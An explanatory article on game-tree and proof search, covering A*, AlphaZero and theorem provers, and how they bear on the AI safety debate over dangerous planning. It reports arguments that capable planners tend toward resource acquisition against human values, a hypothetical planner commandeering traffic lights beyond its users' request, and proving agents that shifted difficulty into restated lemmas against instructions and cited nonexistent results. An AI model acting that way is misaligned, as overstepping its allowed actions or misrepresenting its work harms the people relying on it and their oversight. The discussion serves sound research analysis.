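# Game-tree search between proof search and real-world planning

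## Planning as search, and why game programs matter to the debate

Game-tree search is a way for a computer program to choose its move in a game. The program works out the positions that its possible moves, the replies to them, and the moves after those would lead to, then picks the move whose continuations score best. Programs that find routes on a map or proofs of theorems also plan by search, and AI agents that carry out tasks among people can look ahead in a similar way. Unlike a route finder, a chess program has an opponent who is trying to make its plan fail. AI safety researchers disagree about whether powerful planning is dangerous in itself. Game programs matter to this debate because the best of them outplan every human opponent but pose no threat outside the game.

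### Searching a map

Suppose a town has four places, Home, Market, Bridge and Station, and five one-way roads. From Home it takes 2 minutes to drive to Market and 5 to Bridge. From Market it takes 2 minutes to Bridge and 10 to Station, and from Bridge it takes 4 to Station. A driver at Home wants to catch a train.

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, here the car's location. An action is something the program can choose in a state, here a road to take. The transition rule gives the state that follows from each action. For example, taking the Bridge road from Market puts the car at Bridge. The objective is the rule that scores end states. Here the trip must end at Station, and earlier arrivals score higher.

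The program can follow both roads out of Home, then every road out of the places they reach, until each branch ends at Station. This produces a search tree, the branching set of action sequences that a program considers from its present state. The tree has seven nodes although the town has only four places, because Bridge appears twice and Station three times, once for each way of getting there. *Problem Solving by Searching*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, explains that a state represents a physical configuration, while a node is a bookkeeping record that also includes the path so far and its cost. The route through Bridge takes 9 minutes, the one through Market takes 12, and the one through Market and then Bridge takes 8, so the program returns the 8-minute route.

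Trying everything soon becomes impossible. If every junction offers three roads, there are 59,049 different routes of ten roads and about 3.5 billion of twenty. Programs therefore need a way to judge a state without following every branch below it. A value function does this: it estimates how well things will turn out from a given state. In the town the exact values, in minutes left to Station, are 4 from Bridge, 6 from Market and 8 from Home. Each follows from the values of the places further on:

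V(s) = the smallest, over the available roads a, of c(s, a) + V(s′)

Here c(s, a) is the time road a takes from place s, and s′ is the place where the road ends. Market's value is the smaller of 10 + 0 and 2 + 4.

On a real map the program does not know these numbers in advance, so it uses an estimate that is quick to compute, such as the straight-line distance divided by the top speed. Say the estimate gives 4 minutes from Bridge and 5 from Market. A*, a widely used algorithm, always extends the branch with the lowest total of minutes driven plus estimated minutes left. The branch to Market has a total of 2 + 5 = 7, and the direct road to Bridge has a total of 5 + 4 = 9. The program extends Market first, reaches Bridge that way with a total of 4 + 4 = 8, and then reaches Station in 8 minutes. It can stop there because the estimate never overstates the time left, so the branch with a total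 of 9 cannot lead to a trip shorter than 9 minutes.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. "At Home take the Market road, at Market the Bridge road, at Bridge the Station road" is a policy for the town. Search can produce it, and so can habit. A commuter who once found the 8-minute route by chance and has repeated it ever since follows the same policy without consulting a map. When Bridge closes, a program that searches an updated map switches to the 12-minute route, while the commuter following habit reaches a barrier. It can be hard to tell whether a neural network trained by trial and error is searching or following something like a habit. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* describes one possibility, that the network goes straight from a representation of the situation to an action and never represents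 the outcome, and adds that researchers know little about how such networks choose.

### Consequentialist planning

Consequentialist planning means choosing actions because a search predicts they will lead to outcomes that score highly on the objective. In the debate about AI, "consequentialist" describes only how a system picks its actions, whereas in philosophy "consequentialism" is a moral theory that judges acts by their results.

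Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an abstract version in September 2021, in a written dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo about whether an AI could understand the world better than people do and still have little drive to act on it. He described a broad class of problems as searches for an input x that makes S(R(x)) high, where the function R turns the input into a result and the function S scores that result. For the driver, x is a candidate route, R uses the map to predict where and when the car will end up, and S is the preference for reaching Station early. Yudkowsky put it this way because his usual terms had confused people, who kept inventing slightly altered planners and assuming that these no longer counted. He wanted them to recognise the structure even in a cat, which varies its movements as the mouse moves and still catches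 it.

Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an encyclopedia entry by Yudkowsky and others, describes what such a system needs. It must forecast what each option would lead to, rank the forecast outcomes, and output the option whose outcome ranks highest. When forecasts are uncertain, ranking the outcomes isn't enough. Suppose a traffic jam makes the last road from Bridge take 20 minutes instead of 4 half the time. The usual route then takes either 8 minutes or 24, while the route straight from Market to Station still always takes 12. To catch a train leaving in 15 minutes, the driver should take the 12-minute route, but only the usual route offers a chance of catching a train leaving in 10. Arriving earlier is better in both cases, so the planner also needs numbers for how much better one outcome is than another, which economists call a utility function.

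Arbital calls behaviour like the commuter's "pseudoconsequentialism". One of its examples is a program that learns the video game Pong by repeating whatever won last time. The program's moves look aimed at winning, and they tend to win, but only while the game stays roughly the same.

Much ordinary software meets the definition of consequentialist planning to some degree. Ngo's essay *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) counts a GPS navigator as slightly consequentialist, since it sends drivers around congestion. The essay treats consequentialism as one of six traits that together make a system goal-directed. A navigator has little of the other five, which are awareness of being part of the world, the ability to consider many long plans, sensitivity to distant and long-term effects, internal unity behind one plan, and flexibility when circumstances change. Arbital likewise calls a chess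 program a consequentialist over a narrow domain. It contrasts the program, which forecasts only what happens on the board, with a person, who might make a chess move to win a game, win the game to win a tournament, and win the tournament for the money to rent a car and fetch milk.

### Objectives inside a model and objectives about the world

Arguments about planning often conflate searching inside a model, having an objective about the model's states, and having an objective about the world outside the model.

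Searching inside a model is only computation. *Problem Solving by Searching* calls tree search an "offline, simulated exploration of state space". The route finder tries the Bridge road by looking up a number, without moving a car.

An objective about the model's states scores what happens in the simulation. The route finder gives its top score to the node that reads "Station, 8 minutes". If the bridge collapsed this morning and nobody has corrected the map, the same route still gets the top score, even though the driver can't cross the river. The program wouldn't gain anything by telephoning the roads department, because no fact outside the map changes a score. "Proof complete" and "checkmate" are objectives of this kind when the program applies them to its own record of the proof or the board. The makers of a route finder do want real people to reach real stations. *AGI safety from first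 principles* separates what designers select a system to do well from what the system itself aims at, and a system can be very good at the former without representing it at all.

An objective about the world would score whether the actual driver reaches the actual station. A system with that objective would have reason to correct an out-of-date map and to change a red light. Its action set is everything it can do, whether or not its users ask for it. If that set includes switching traffic lights, and the system's model includes those lights, the highest-scoring plan may be to hold every other car in town at a red light. The search procedure that finds this plan could be identical to the one that found a route on the map.

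Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how far apart the two kinds of objective are by imagining a planner. Ngo proposed a system that receives a description of a situation and a goal and returns a plan. He supposed that its users describe a hypothetical situation, which seemed to him to make the system different from an agent pursuing a goal in its actual situation. Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction made sense and said the planner might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". But he added that if the users described the actual world as the hypothetical situation, they would have the dangerous planner without changing anything inside it. Nate Soares, the moderator, noted that the planner would still only describe its plans, whereas an agent would carry them out. Yudkowsky answered that one line of surrounding software would remove that difference.

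This reply is strong against a planner whose model can describe the whole world, including people, but much weaker against the route finder. A route finder loads maps of real towns every day, and its plans are still only about roads because the map contains nothing else. The safety of an objective confined to a model therefore depends heavily on what the model can represent.

### The dispute over hard tasks

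Some researchers hold that any AI able to do very hard things must plan over outcomes, and will therefore tend towards dangerous strategies. Others answer that theorem provers search extensively without being dangerous, a point Ngo and Yudkowsky debated in 2021. Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, set out the case for danger as a dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. The argument starts from a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the promising plans involve acquiring resources, since resources help with almost anything. Most ways of acquiring resources conflict with what people value, because human values are complicated and few plans happen to respect them. Wentworth's point, as Raemon paraphrases it, is that this is a fact about the list itself, so it would hold even for a system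 that only answered questions.

Ngo replied in the comments by replacing "cure cancer" with a series of tasks that ran from beating a chess grandmaster, through solving the Riemann hypothesis, to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form for each task, but it clearly fails for chess. Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, and he was willing to concede it for the galaxy. The argument therefore needs a further premise about which tasks are dangerous, and the post did not supply one.

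The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers and one of Ngo's examples, has since been proved. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) recounts that the number theorist Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026 while working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and released the proof only as computer code. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified all 17 million lines. No catastrophe accompanied the proof, which so far fits Ngo's guess. It is weaker evidence for the idea of a harmless specialist, because Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and talks with people.

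Chess programs matter to the debate because they search hard against an opponent. Someone who believes planning is dangerous can also say that proof search is harmless because it has no opponent, but cannot say the same of chess programs. In the town example, the transition rule can include ordinary roadworks, much as it could include bad weather. A rival who closes a road because the driver is heading for it is harder to fit in, since the best route now depends on what the rival will do. The program could prepare for the worst possible closure, or learn from past trips that this rival usually closes Bridge. It could also represent what the rival believes. A feint towards Bridge, which works by giving the rival a false belief, then becomes a plan worth considering.

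Several commenters on Raemon's post tried to identify which feature of a task makes it dangerous. DaemonicSigil pointed to the task's difficulty and its isolation from the real world. FireStormOOO thought that even writing a great poem might be doubtful, because a poet has to model human beings and "that's where trouble starts". These answers raise two questions. The first is whether proof search, game playing and planning among people lie on a single scale of increasing danger, or differ in several separate ways that merely tend to increase together. A chess program has an opponent in every line it searches but has never posed a danger to one, so the second question is whether the risk depends on the presence of another agent or on how the planner represents that agent.

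## Puzzles and formal proofs: search with no opponent

The simplest searches to compare with chess are those in which only the program makes moves, such as solving sliding-tile puzzles and finding formal proofs. A puzzle's solution is a single sequence of moves, but a proof branches much as a game does, even though the program has no opponent.

### A* on a sliding puzzle

The 8-puzzle is a 3×3 frame that holds eight numbered tiles and one empty square. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap. *Predicting the Performance of IDA\* using Conditional Distributions* (2014) puts the number of reachable positions at 181,440, and at about ten trillion for the 4×4 version. Suppose the program starts from the position on the left and has to reach the one on the right:

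```
1 4 2        _ 1 2
3 5 _        3 4 5
6 7 8        6 7 8
```

A* works here as it did in the town, with slides in place of minutes. Its total for a position n is

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of slides made so far and h(n) is an estimate of the number still needed. The usual estimate for this puzzle is the Manhattan distance. For each tile, the program counts how many rows and columns the tile is from its final place, then adds up the counts. At the start, tiles 1, 4 and 5 are each one square out of place, so h is 3.

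Expanding a position means generating every position one slide away. A* always expands the position with the lowest f among those generated but not yet expanded. The table leaves out slides that undo the last one.

| Position expanded | Slide | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Start | 2 down | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Start | 8 up | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| After 5 right | 4 down | 2 | 1 | 3 |
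| After 5 right | 3 right | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| After 5 right | 7 up | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| After 5 right, 4 down | 1 right | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| After 5 right, 4 down | 2 left | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The program finishes after three expansions and never looks beyond the five positions with an f of 5. As in the town, it can stop there because the estimate never exceeds the number of moves left. Each slide moves one tile by one square, so it can lower the Manhattan distance by at most 1. Researchers call such an estimate admissible. *Additive Pattern Database Heuristics* (2011) explains that with an admissible estimate, A*, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael published in 1968, always returns a shortest solution if one exists. The estimate can still be much too low, because tiles that have to pass each other in a row must make detours.

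### Goals, tactics and subgoals

Lean is a programming language in which people and programs write proofs that a computer can check. The statement to prove is called the goal. A tactic is a command that replaces a goal with subgoals, and proving all the subgoals proves the goal. If a tactic leaves no subgoals, the goal is proved.

Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, give a small example. The goal is to show that if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k, for whole numbers n, m and k. The tactic "induction on k" leaves two subgoals:

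- n + 0 ≤ m + 0
- if n + k ≤ m + k, then n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1

The assumption n ≤ m proves the case of zero. For the other subgoal, a theorem from Lean's library removes the "+ 1" from both sides. This leaves a statement identical to that subgoal's assumption, so one more tactic finishes the proof. A checker inside Lean verifies the steps. Lample and colleagues ran it after every tactic, because tactics sometimes build faulty proofs that the checker must catch.

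A program that searches for such proofs explores an AND/OR tree. A goal is an OR node, because it needs only one working tactic. The subgoals that a tactic leaves form an AND node, because the program must prove all of them for the tactic to succeed. In the example, it must prove both the case for zero and the step from k to k + 1.

A successful proof search finds a tactic for the goal, then a tactic for each subgoal that the first tactic produces, and so on until no subgoals remain. A forced win in chess has the same form, with moves in place of tactics and the opponent's replies in place of subgoals.

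### HyperTree Proof Search

Lample and colleagues used this likeness in their prover, which later systems have far surpassed. The prover adapts the search of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. The prover's policy network proposes tactics for a goal, and its critic network, the value function, estimates the probability that the program can prove the goal. For each goal g and tactic t, the program records N(g, t), how many times it has selected t at g, and W(g, t), the sum of the values those selections returned. The average value, Q(g, t), is W divided by N.

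The search repeats a cycle of selection, expansion and back-up. During selection, the program starts at the theorem and picks the tactic with the highest score. Apart from a correction for searches that run in parallel, one version of the score is

Q(g, t) + c · P(t | g) · √(total selections at g) / (1 + N(g, t))

P(t | g) is the probability that the policy network gives to the tactic, and the constant c sets the weight of exploration. A tactic with a high probability that the program has rarely tried gets a large second term. As the program selects the tactic more often, that term shrinks and the choice depends more on the average result Q.

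At this stage, AlphaZero follows a single line of moves down the tree, whereas HyperTree Proof Search follows every subgoal of the tactic it chooses. It picks a tactic for each subgoal and continues until every branch ends in a goal that it has either solved or not yet expanded. The chosen tactics form a partial proof of the theorem, and proving the unexpanded goals would complete it.

During expansion, the policy network generates several tactics for each of those open goals, and the proof assistant runs them. A valid tactic either proves the goal or adds new subgoals to the tree. If every tactic fails, the program marks the goal invalid and removes the tactics that led to it.

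The back-up step then carries values from the edge to the theorem. A solved goal counts as 1, an invalid goal as 0, and any other open goal as whatever the critic estimates. The value of a parent is the product of its children's values:

v(g) = v(subgoal 1) × v(subgoal 2) × …

Suppose a tactic splits a theorem into subgoals A and B. A has split further into a solved goal and one that the critic estimates has a 0.1 probability of being proved, while B has led to a single goal with an estimated probability of 0.5. The theorem's value for this cycle is 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the subgoals succeed or fail independently, an assumption Lample and colleagues made for simplicity.

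Completed searches also supply training data for both networks. Lample and colleagues measured the effect on Metamath, a proof system whose only rule is substitution. Using networks trained on human proofs, the search proved 65.4% of held-out theorems, against 56.5% for the earlier prover GPT-f. When the program practised on the statements of those theorems, without seeing their proofs, the share rose to 82.6%. For theorems it had not practised on, training raised the share from 61.2% to 72.4%, so some of the larger gain was specific to the practised statements. The program solved 41.0% of a test set of competition problems in Lean, against 36.6% for GPT-f. Removing the critic, which serves as the value function, lowered the share proved by 5.2 percentage points on Metamath test theorems and by 12.5 on a set of mathematical identities.

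Lample and colleagues describe proving as computing the value of positions in a min/max tree, where "max" stands for finding one good tactic and "min" for the requirement that all its subgoals hold. They also list ways in which proving differs from a game. A chess position has a limited number of moves, whereas the number of possible tactics is unlimited. The program has to sample tactics from a language model, and if every sample fails, it has learned nothing about where to look next. Exploring a weak move in chess or Go can still be informative because the move does not necessarily lose, whereas a bad tactic often leaves subgoals that are impossible to prove, and the program can spend much of its effort on them.

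The remaining difference is in the "min" part of the tree. AlphaZero can concentrate on its opponent's most likely replies, whereas a prover has to prove every subgoal. A search limited to the most likely branches might neglect a subgoal that looks easy but is impossible. Searching all the subgoals at once avoids this, and it is practical because most tactics leave only one or two.

### The product rule and the minimax rule

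The difference can change which action a program should take. Suppose tactic 1 leaves two subgoals, each with a 0.7 chance of being proved, and tactic 2 leaves one subgoal with a 0.6 chance.

| | Chances of the subgoals | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic 1 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| Tactic 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Tactic 2 scores higher under the product rule, but tactic 1 scores higher under minimax, which values a move by the worst reply to it. A prover that chooses tactic 1 must prove both subgoals, and its chance of doing so is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. In a game, the two subgoals would be positions that the opponent chooses between. The program would have to play only one of them, and it would win 70% of the time whichever one the opponent picked.

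This assumes that the opponent has no more information about the two positions than the program does. If each position were in fact either a win or a loss for the program, and the opponent could tell which, it would pick a loss for the program whenever there was one, and the program's chance would fall back to 0.49. Once the program has determined every value, the two rules agree, since both give 1 if all the branches succeed and 0 if any branch fails. The min/max description of proving is therefore exact for a finished search, and the rules differ only while the program is still estimating values.

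The figure of 0.49 is also correct only if the two subgoals of tactic 1 are independent. If the same missing lemma would settle both, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of proving both is 0.7. If they never fail together, the chance is 0.4. Tactic 1 is the better choice whenever the true chance is above 0.6.

Some provers do use a minimum, including AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind (2024) announced as part of a system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its value function estimates the negative of the number of tactics that the longest remaining branch of the proof needs (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). If one subgoal needs three more tactics and another needs seven, the pair is worth −7, the smaller of −3 and −7. This rewards splitting a problem into parts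 of similar difficulty, and the search also gives priority to whichever subgoal looks hardest. The search behaves much as if an adversary were choosing the subgoal, yet Hubert and colleagues call theorem proving "analogous to a single-player game".

### Proving with one player or two

Färber, Kaliszyk and Urban had already considered both ways of setting up the game in *Monte Carlo Connection Prover* (2016). They were adding Monte Carlo tree search to leanCoP, a prover unrelated to Lean. This search tries random continuations and concentrates on those that have gone well. A leanCoP proof consists of branches, and the program has to close them all.

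In the one-player version, the player applies rules to open branches, wins by closing all of them, and loses if some branch allows no further rule. The two-player version adds a challenger, who picks an open branch and a statement within it, and the prover must respond by closing the branch or reducing it to new ones. The challenger wins if the prover can do neither, and the prover wins when no open branches are left.

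Färber and colleagues chose a single-player search, although they saw an advantage in having a challenger. A good challenger would send the search to the hardest branches early, so the program would abandon hopeless attempts sooner. But a single player could get much the same benefit by sorting the branches by difficulty beforehand. Adding a challenger could also enlarge the search considerably, because their search method tries every available move at least once, including the challenger's.

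Their guided search solved 64 problems on a competition benchmark, compared with 49 for unguided random search and 84 for the best conventional strategy. The conventional strategy had missed 15 of those 64. They first scored an unfinished proof by multiplying the estimated chances of its parts, but a single badly rated part often reduced the whole product to 0, so they tried the minimum and several kinds of average instead. They chose between a product and a minimum based on how well each guided the search, regardless of how many players they imagined.

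Daniel Whalen explored the other option in his prover *Holophrasm* (2016). Lample and colleagues describe it as one player choosing the best tactic while the other picks the most difficult goal. Both arrangements can search for proofs of the same theorem, and a valid proof from either is equally good. The added player decides which goal to work on next. It has no private information, and it can only pick goals that the prover has to prove anyway.

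### Proof-number search

Researchers have also applied ideas from proofs to games. Proof-number search, which the Dutch computer scientist Victor Allis invented, treats the claim "the player to move can force a win" as a theorem to prove. *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Kowalski, Soemers and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Positions where the program moves are OR nodes, because it needs only one winning move, and positions where the opponent moves are AND nodes, because a forced win has to work against every reply.

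Each node has a proof number, the smallest number of unexplored positions that the program would have to prove won in order to prove the node. Its disproof number is the smallest number that the program would have to disprove in order to refute the node. An unexplored position starts with 1 for both. A won position has a proof number of 0 and a disproof number of infinity, and a lost or drawn one has the reverse. The numbers then pass up the tree:

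- At an OR node, the proof number is the minimum over the children and the disproof number is the sum.
- At an AND node, the proof number is the sum over the children and the disproof number is the minimum.

Suppose the program can play move A or move B. The opponent has three replies to A, all unexplored, so A has a proof number of 3 and a disproof number of 1. The opponent has two replies to B. The program has already proved that one of them loses, and the other is unexplored, so B has a proof number of 0 + 1 = 1 and a disproof number of 1. The root's proof number is 1, the smaller of 3 and 1, and its disproof number is 1 + 1 = 2.

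The program chooses which position to examine next by following the smallest proof number at each OR node and the smallest disproof number at each AND node. Here it plays B and examines the one unexplored reply. If that position is also won, the program has proved a forced win and can ignore A. If it is lost, B's proof number becomes infinite, the root's rises to 3, and the program turns to A.

An AND node uses a sum for the same reason that HyperTree Proof Search uses a product. A proof of a forced win must cover every reply the opponent could make, even though the opponent will make only one in an actual game. The method needs no information about which reply the opponent prefers, or even whether the opponent wants to win.

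For games with more than two players, Kowalski and colleagues keep a separate set of proof numbers for each player. In each set, that player's own turns are OR nodes and everyone else's are AND nodes. They call this assumption "paranoid" because a win counts as proved only if it would hold against any combination of moves by the others, who may be competing among themselves. When they combined these numbers with Monte Carlo tree search, they got win rates of around 80% in eight of the eleven board games they tested and above 60% in the other three.

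An AND node means that a plan must succeed on every branch below it. In chess, an opponent chooses which branch is played, whereas in a proof every branch must be proved and nobody chooses among them. Similarly, a driver who wanted a plan that worked whichever single road was flooded would need AND nodes for the weather. Since a search can have AND nodes without an opponent, finding them in a program's search is not evidence that the program represents another agent.

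### From search trees to simple loops

In 2026, some of the strongest provers no longer had an explicit search tree. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) compares several designs within AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system. The basic agent gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro language model a Lean file with a placeholder for the proof. The model reasons in words, edits the file, receives any error messages from Lean, and tries again. If a session ends with placeholders still in the file, the model adds a note about what it has learned, and the next session continues from there. Several copies can work on a problem independently.

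The full agent can also send subgoals to AlphaProof, which may return a proof, a disproof or a failure message. Copies of the agent share a collection of unfinished proofs. Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so it can't rank the unfinished ones. Instead, a cheaper language model compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system turns the results of these "matches" into Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players, and uses the ratings to choose which drafts to develop.

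Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent on 353 open problems connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved nine, at a few hundred dollars each. Two of the problems had been open for 56 years. They also tried the simpler designs on those nine, and the basic agent solved all of them. The full agent cost between a fifth and half as much as the basic agent on two of the harder problems, but about twice as much on most of the rest. Neither AlphaProof's tree search alone nor the basic agent with smaller language models solved any of the nine.

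The result shows that a strong language model and a checker can reach research-level proofs without a hand-built tree. It does not show that the two agents are equally capable. The full agent had already solved all nine problems, so the comparison could not reveal whether the basic agent would solve any of the 344 on which the full agent failed.

The failures also show that splitting a goal does not necessarily make it easier to prove. The full agent often moved the entire difficulty of a problem into one helper lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when instructed not to. In the AND/OR tree, this replaced a goal with a single subgoal that was just as hard. In other cases, the agent relied on "established" results that did not exist. Lean does not count either kind of draft as a proof while the placeholder remains.

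By October 2026 the case for simple loops was stronger. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) presents a loop that prescribes no plan, decomposition or search structure. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the loop solved 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it settled eight of 236 research problems listed as open. On five open Erdős problems, using the same language model as AlphaProof Nexus, it achieved a better combination of cost and success than the full Nexus agent. Loops that gave the model a less efficient connection to Lean did markedly worse, so simplicity was not enough by itself. Some successful attempts were also very long, and one ran for 95 hours.

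A proof from such a loop still has the AND/OR form, because Lean accepts it only if every subgoal has a proof. The language model now selects which subgoal to work on as part of its reasoning, which leaves no table of visit counts and values to inspect.

The Lean file still defines the objective, so these systems also prove statements that nobody meant to ask about. In two of the Erdős problems, the full Nexus agent found proofs that depended on an unintended reading of "density". It solved both again after the researchers corrected the wording. The Poincaré conjecture was proved in 2003, but Moalla and colleagues' loop produced a short disproof of the Lean version because it lacked one of the hypotheses.

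## Chess and Go: search against an assumed opponent

A program that looks ahead in chess or Go must assume how its opponent will choose moves. Minimax search, which chess programs have used for decades, assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. AlphaZero instead works out the opponent's replies with the same network and search it uses for its own moves.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

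Suppose a program can play move L or move R, and the opponent has two replies to each. Each resulting position has a score that measures how good it is for the program, so the opponent prefers low scores.

```
          program to move
          /             \
         L               R
    opponent's       opponent's
      reply            reply
     /     \          /     \
    3       5        2       9
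```

Minimax means choosing the move whose worst outcome, over all the opponent's replies, is best. If the program can play L or R, and the worst outcome is 3 after L and 2 after R, it plays L, and the position is worth 3. In a deeper tree, the program works from the bottom up, taking the largest value where it moves and the smallest where the opponent moves.

Alpha-beta pruning finds the same value with less work. Once the program has examined both replies to L, it is sure of at least 3. It then finds that the first reply to R leads to a 2. The opponent could choose that reply, so R is worth at most 2, and the program can reject it without examining the 9. In a deeper search the program keeps track of alpha, the score it can already force, and beta, the score the opponent can already hold it to. It abandons a branch as soon as it can tell that the branch's value won't fall between them.

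The saving depends on the order of the search. If the program had looked at the 9 first, it would still have had to look at the 2. With b moves in every position and a search d moves deep, a full search examines b^d final positions. With the best possible ordering and an even d, alpha-beta examines only 2·b^(d/2) − 1, which is three of the four in the example. With 30 legal moves in every position and a search six moves deep, it examines 53,999 final positions instead of 729 million.

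Most chess games are far too long to search to the end, so a program stops at some depth and applies a value function there. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017), which introduced AlphaZero, describes how Stockfish, then the leading chess program, did this. Stockfish first played out any pending captures and checks, because its estimates were unreliable in the middle of an exchange. It then added up hand-written features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. It also ran shallow searches to order the moves for deeper ones, and skipped some branches using rules of thumb that, unlike alpha-beta pruning, can change the result of the search. One such rule assumes that passing would be worse than making a move, which is false in some endgames.

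### Monte Carlo tree search in AlphaZero

This approach worked poorly for Go. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody managed to write successful rules of thumb for the game, so programs had to learn from recorded games or from playing against themselves. AlphaZero replaces the hand-written features with a neural network. For each position, the network returns a probability for each move, called the prior, and a value between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.

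The program runs many simulations from the current position. Each one follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the program has not yet evaluated. At each step it picks the move with the highest score, using the rule that HyperTree Proof Search adapted for tactics. The score is the average value Q plus a bonus of c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N), where P is now the move's prior. Suppose c is 1 and the program has run nine simulations through a position with two legal moves.

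| Move | N | Q | P | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.7 × 3 / 9 = 0.23 | 0.53 |
| B | 1 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 3 / 2 = 0.45 | 0.55 |

The next simulation plays B despite its lower average, because the program has hardly tried it. The simulation then picks a reply for the opponent by the same formula and reaches a new position with the program to move. Suppose the network gives that position a value of −0.1 for the player to move. The search changes the sign each time it steps back up the tree. The opponent's reply gets +0.1, since what is bad for the program is good for the opponent, and move B gets −0.1. B's average falls to 0 and its score to 0.32, so the following simulation returns to A.

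The change of sign turns a search for one player into a search for two. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 1, so the change takes the form 1 − v. They point out that this relies on the game being zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. If both players could gain at once, a single number would not describe the interests of both.

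AlphaZero also averages the values below a move, whereas minimax takes the worst. In the tree with L and R, averaging the replies equally would wrongly favor R, with 5.5 against 4 for L. But the selection rule also applies on the opponent's turns, and it sends most simulations to the replies that look best for the opponent. If nine in ten go to the opponent's better reply, L is worth 3.2 and R 2.7, so L correctly ranks higher. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because its errors tend to cancel out over many positions, while minimax can carry the largest error to the top of the tree.

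### Learning from self-play

Self-play means training a program by having it play against copies of itself. AlphaZero began with random network settings and the rules of the game. In training it ran 800 simulations before each move, for both sides, and chose moves in proportion to how often the simulations had visited them. At the end of a game, the result z was −1, 0 or +1. Silver and colleagues then adjusted the network to reduce

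(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + a small penalty on large weights

The first term pulls the value v towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities p towards π, the shares of visits in the search. Suppose the network gave priors of 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, but the search visited A 200 times and B 600 times. The training targets are then 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. The network learns to predict in one evaluation what the search took 800 simulations to find, so the next search starts from better priors.

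AlphaZero trained at chess for nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, playing 44 million games, and overtook Stockfish after four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Trained separately on Go, it beat an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo Zero, by 60 games to 40.

Alpha-beta search remained competitive after the match. Stockfish later adopted a small neural network for its value function, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives its Elo rating in April 2026 as 3652, against 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. A player 400 Elo points ahead should score about 91%. The order is not settled, however, because *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leela with the paper's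 new network won a knockout tournament by beating Stockfish in the final.

### What the opponent is

Minimax models an opponent who always chooses the reply that gives the program the lowest score. When the search stops before the end of the game, that score is an estimate from the program's own value function, so the modelled opponent can miss a strong reply if the value function underestimates its danger.

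AlphaZero uses the same network to choose moves for both sides in its search. On the opponent's turn, the network assigns a probability to each reply and evaluates the resulting positions. A reply with a low probability gets few simulations, so AlphaZero can miss a strong reply by the opponent just as it can miss a strong move of its own.

Minimax and AlphaZero both search against an assumed opponent, represented only as the worst case or as an equilibrium player. Neither uses anything learned about the real opponent. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Two players who follow minimax perfectly are in equilibrium, and the copy of itself that AlphaZero plays against approximates such a player.

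An assumed opponent has no beliefs, habits or personal history. AlphaZero's network receives the last eight positions and a count of repetitions, which matter for the rules about draws, but no name, rating or record of earlier games. The program therefore treats a human champion and a beginner identically if they reach the same position by the same moves. Its search tree contains only legal moves, so it has no branch for persuading the opponent to resign, tiring them out or threatening them.

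### Why the worst case is enough

A program can ignore all this and still play perfectly, because a minimax strategy guarantees at least the minimax value against any opponent. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. When the game ends, the program receives exactly the value of the final position. Now suppose the guarantee holds for every position one move later. On its own turn, the program moves to the position with the highest value, which is the value of the present position. On the opponent's turn, the present value is the lowest of those available, so every reply leads to a position worth at least as much. The guarantee therefore holds for the present position too, and repeating this step extends it back to the first move. In the example, L brings 3 or 5, so the program gets at least 3 whether the opponent is brilliant, careless or choosing at random.

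The argument depends on the program being able to see the whole position. If it couldn't tell two positions apart, as when an opponent holds hidden cards, it would have to play the same way in both. When everything is visible, the opponent could know the program's full strategy in advance without lowering the guarantee.

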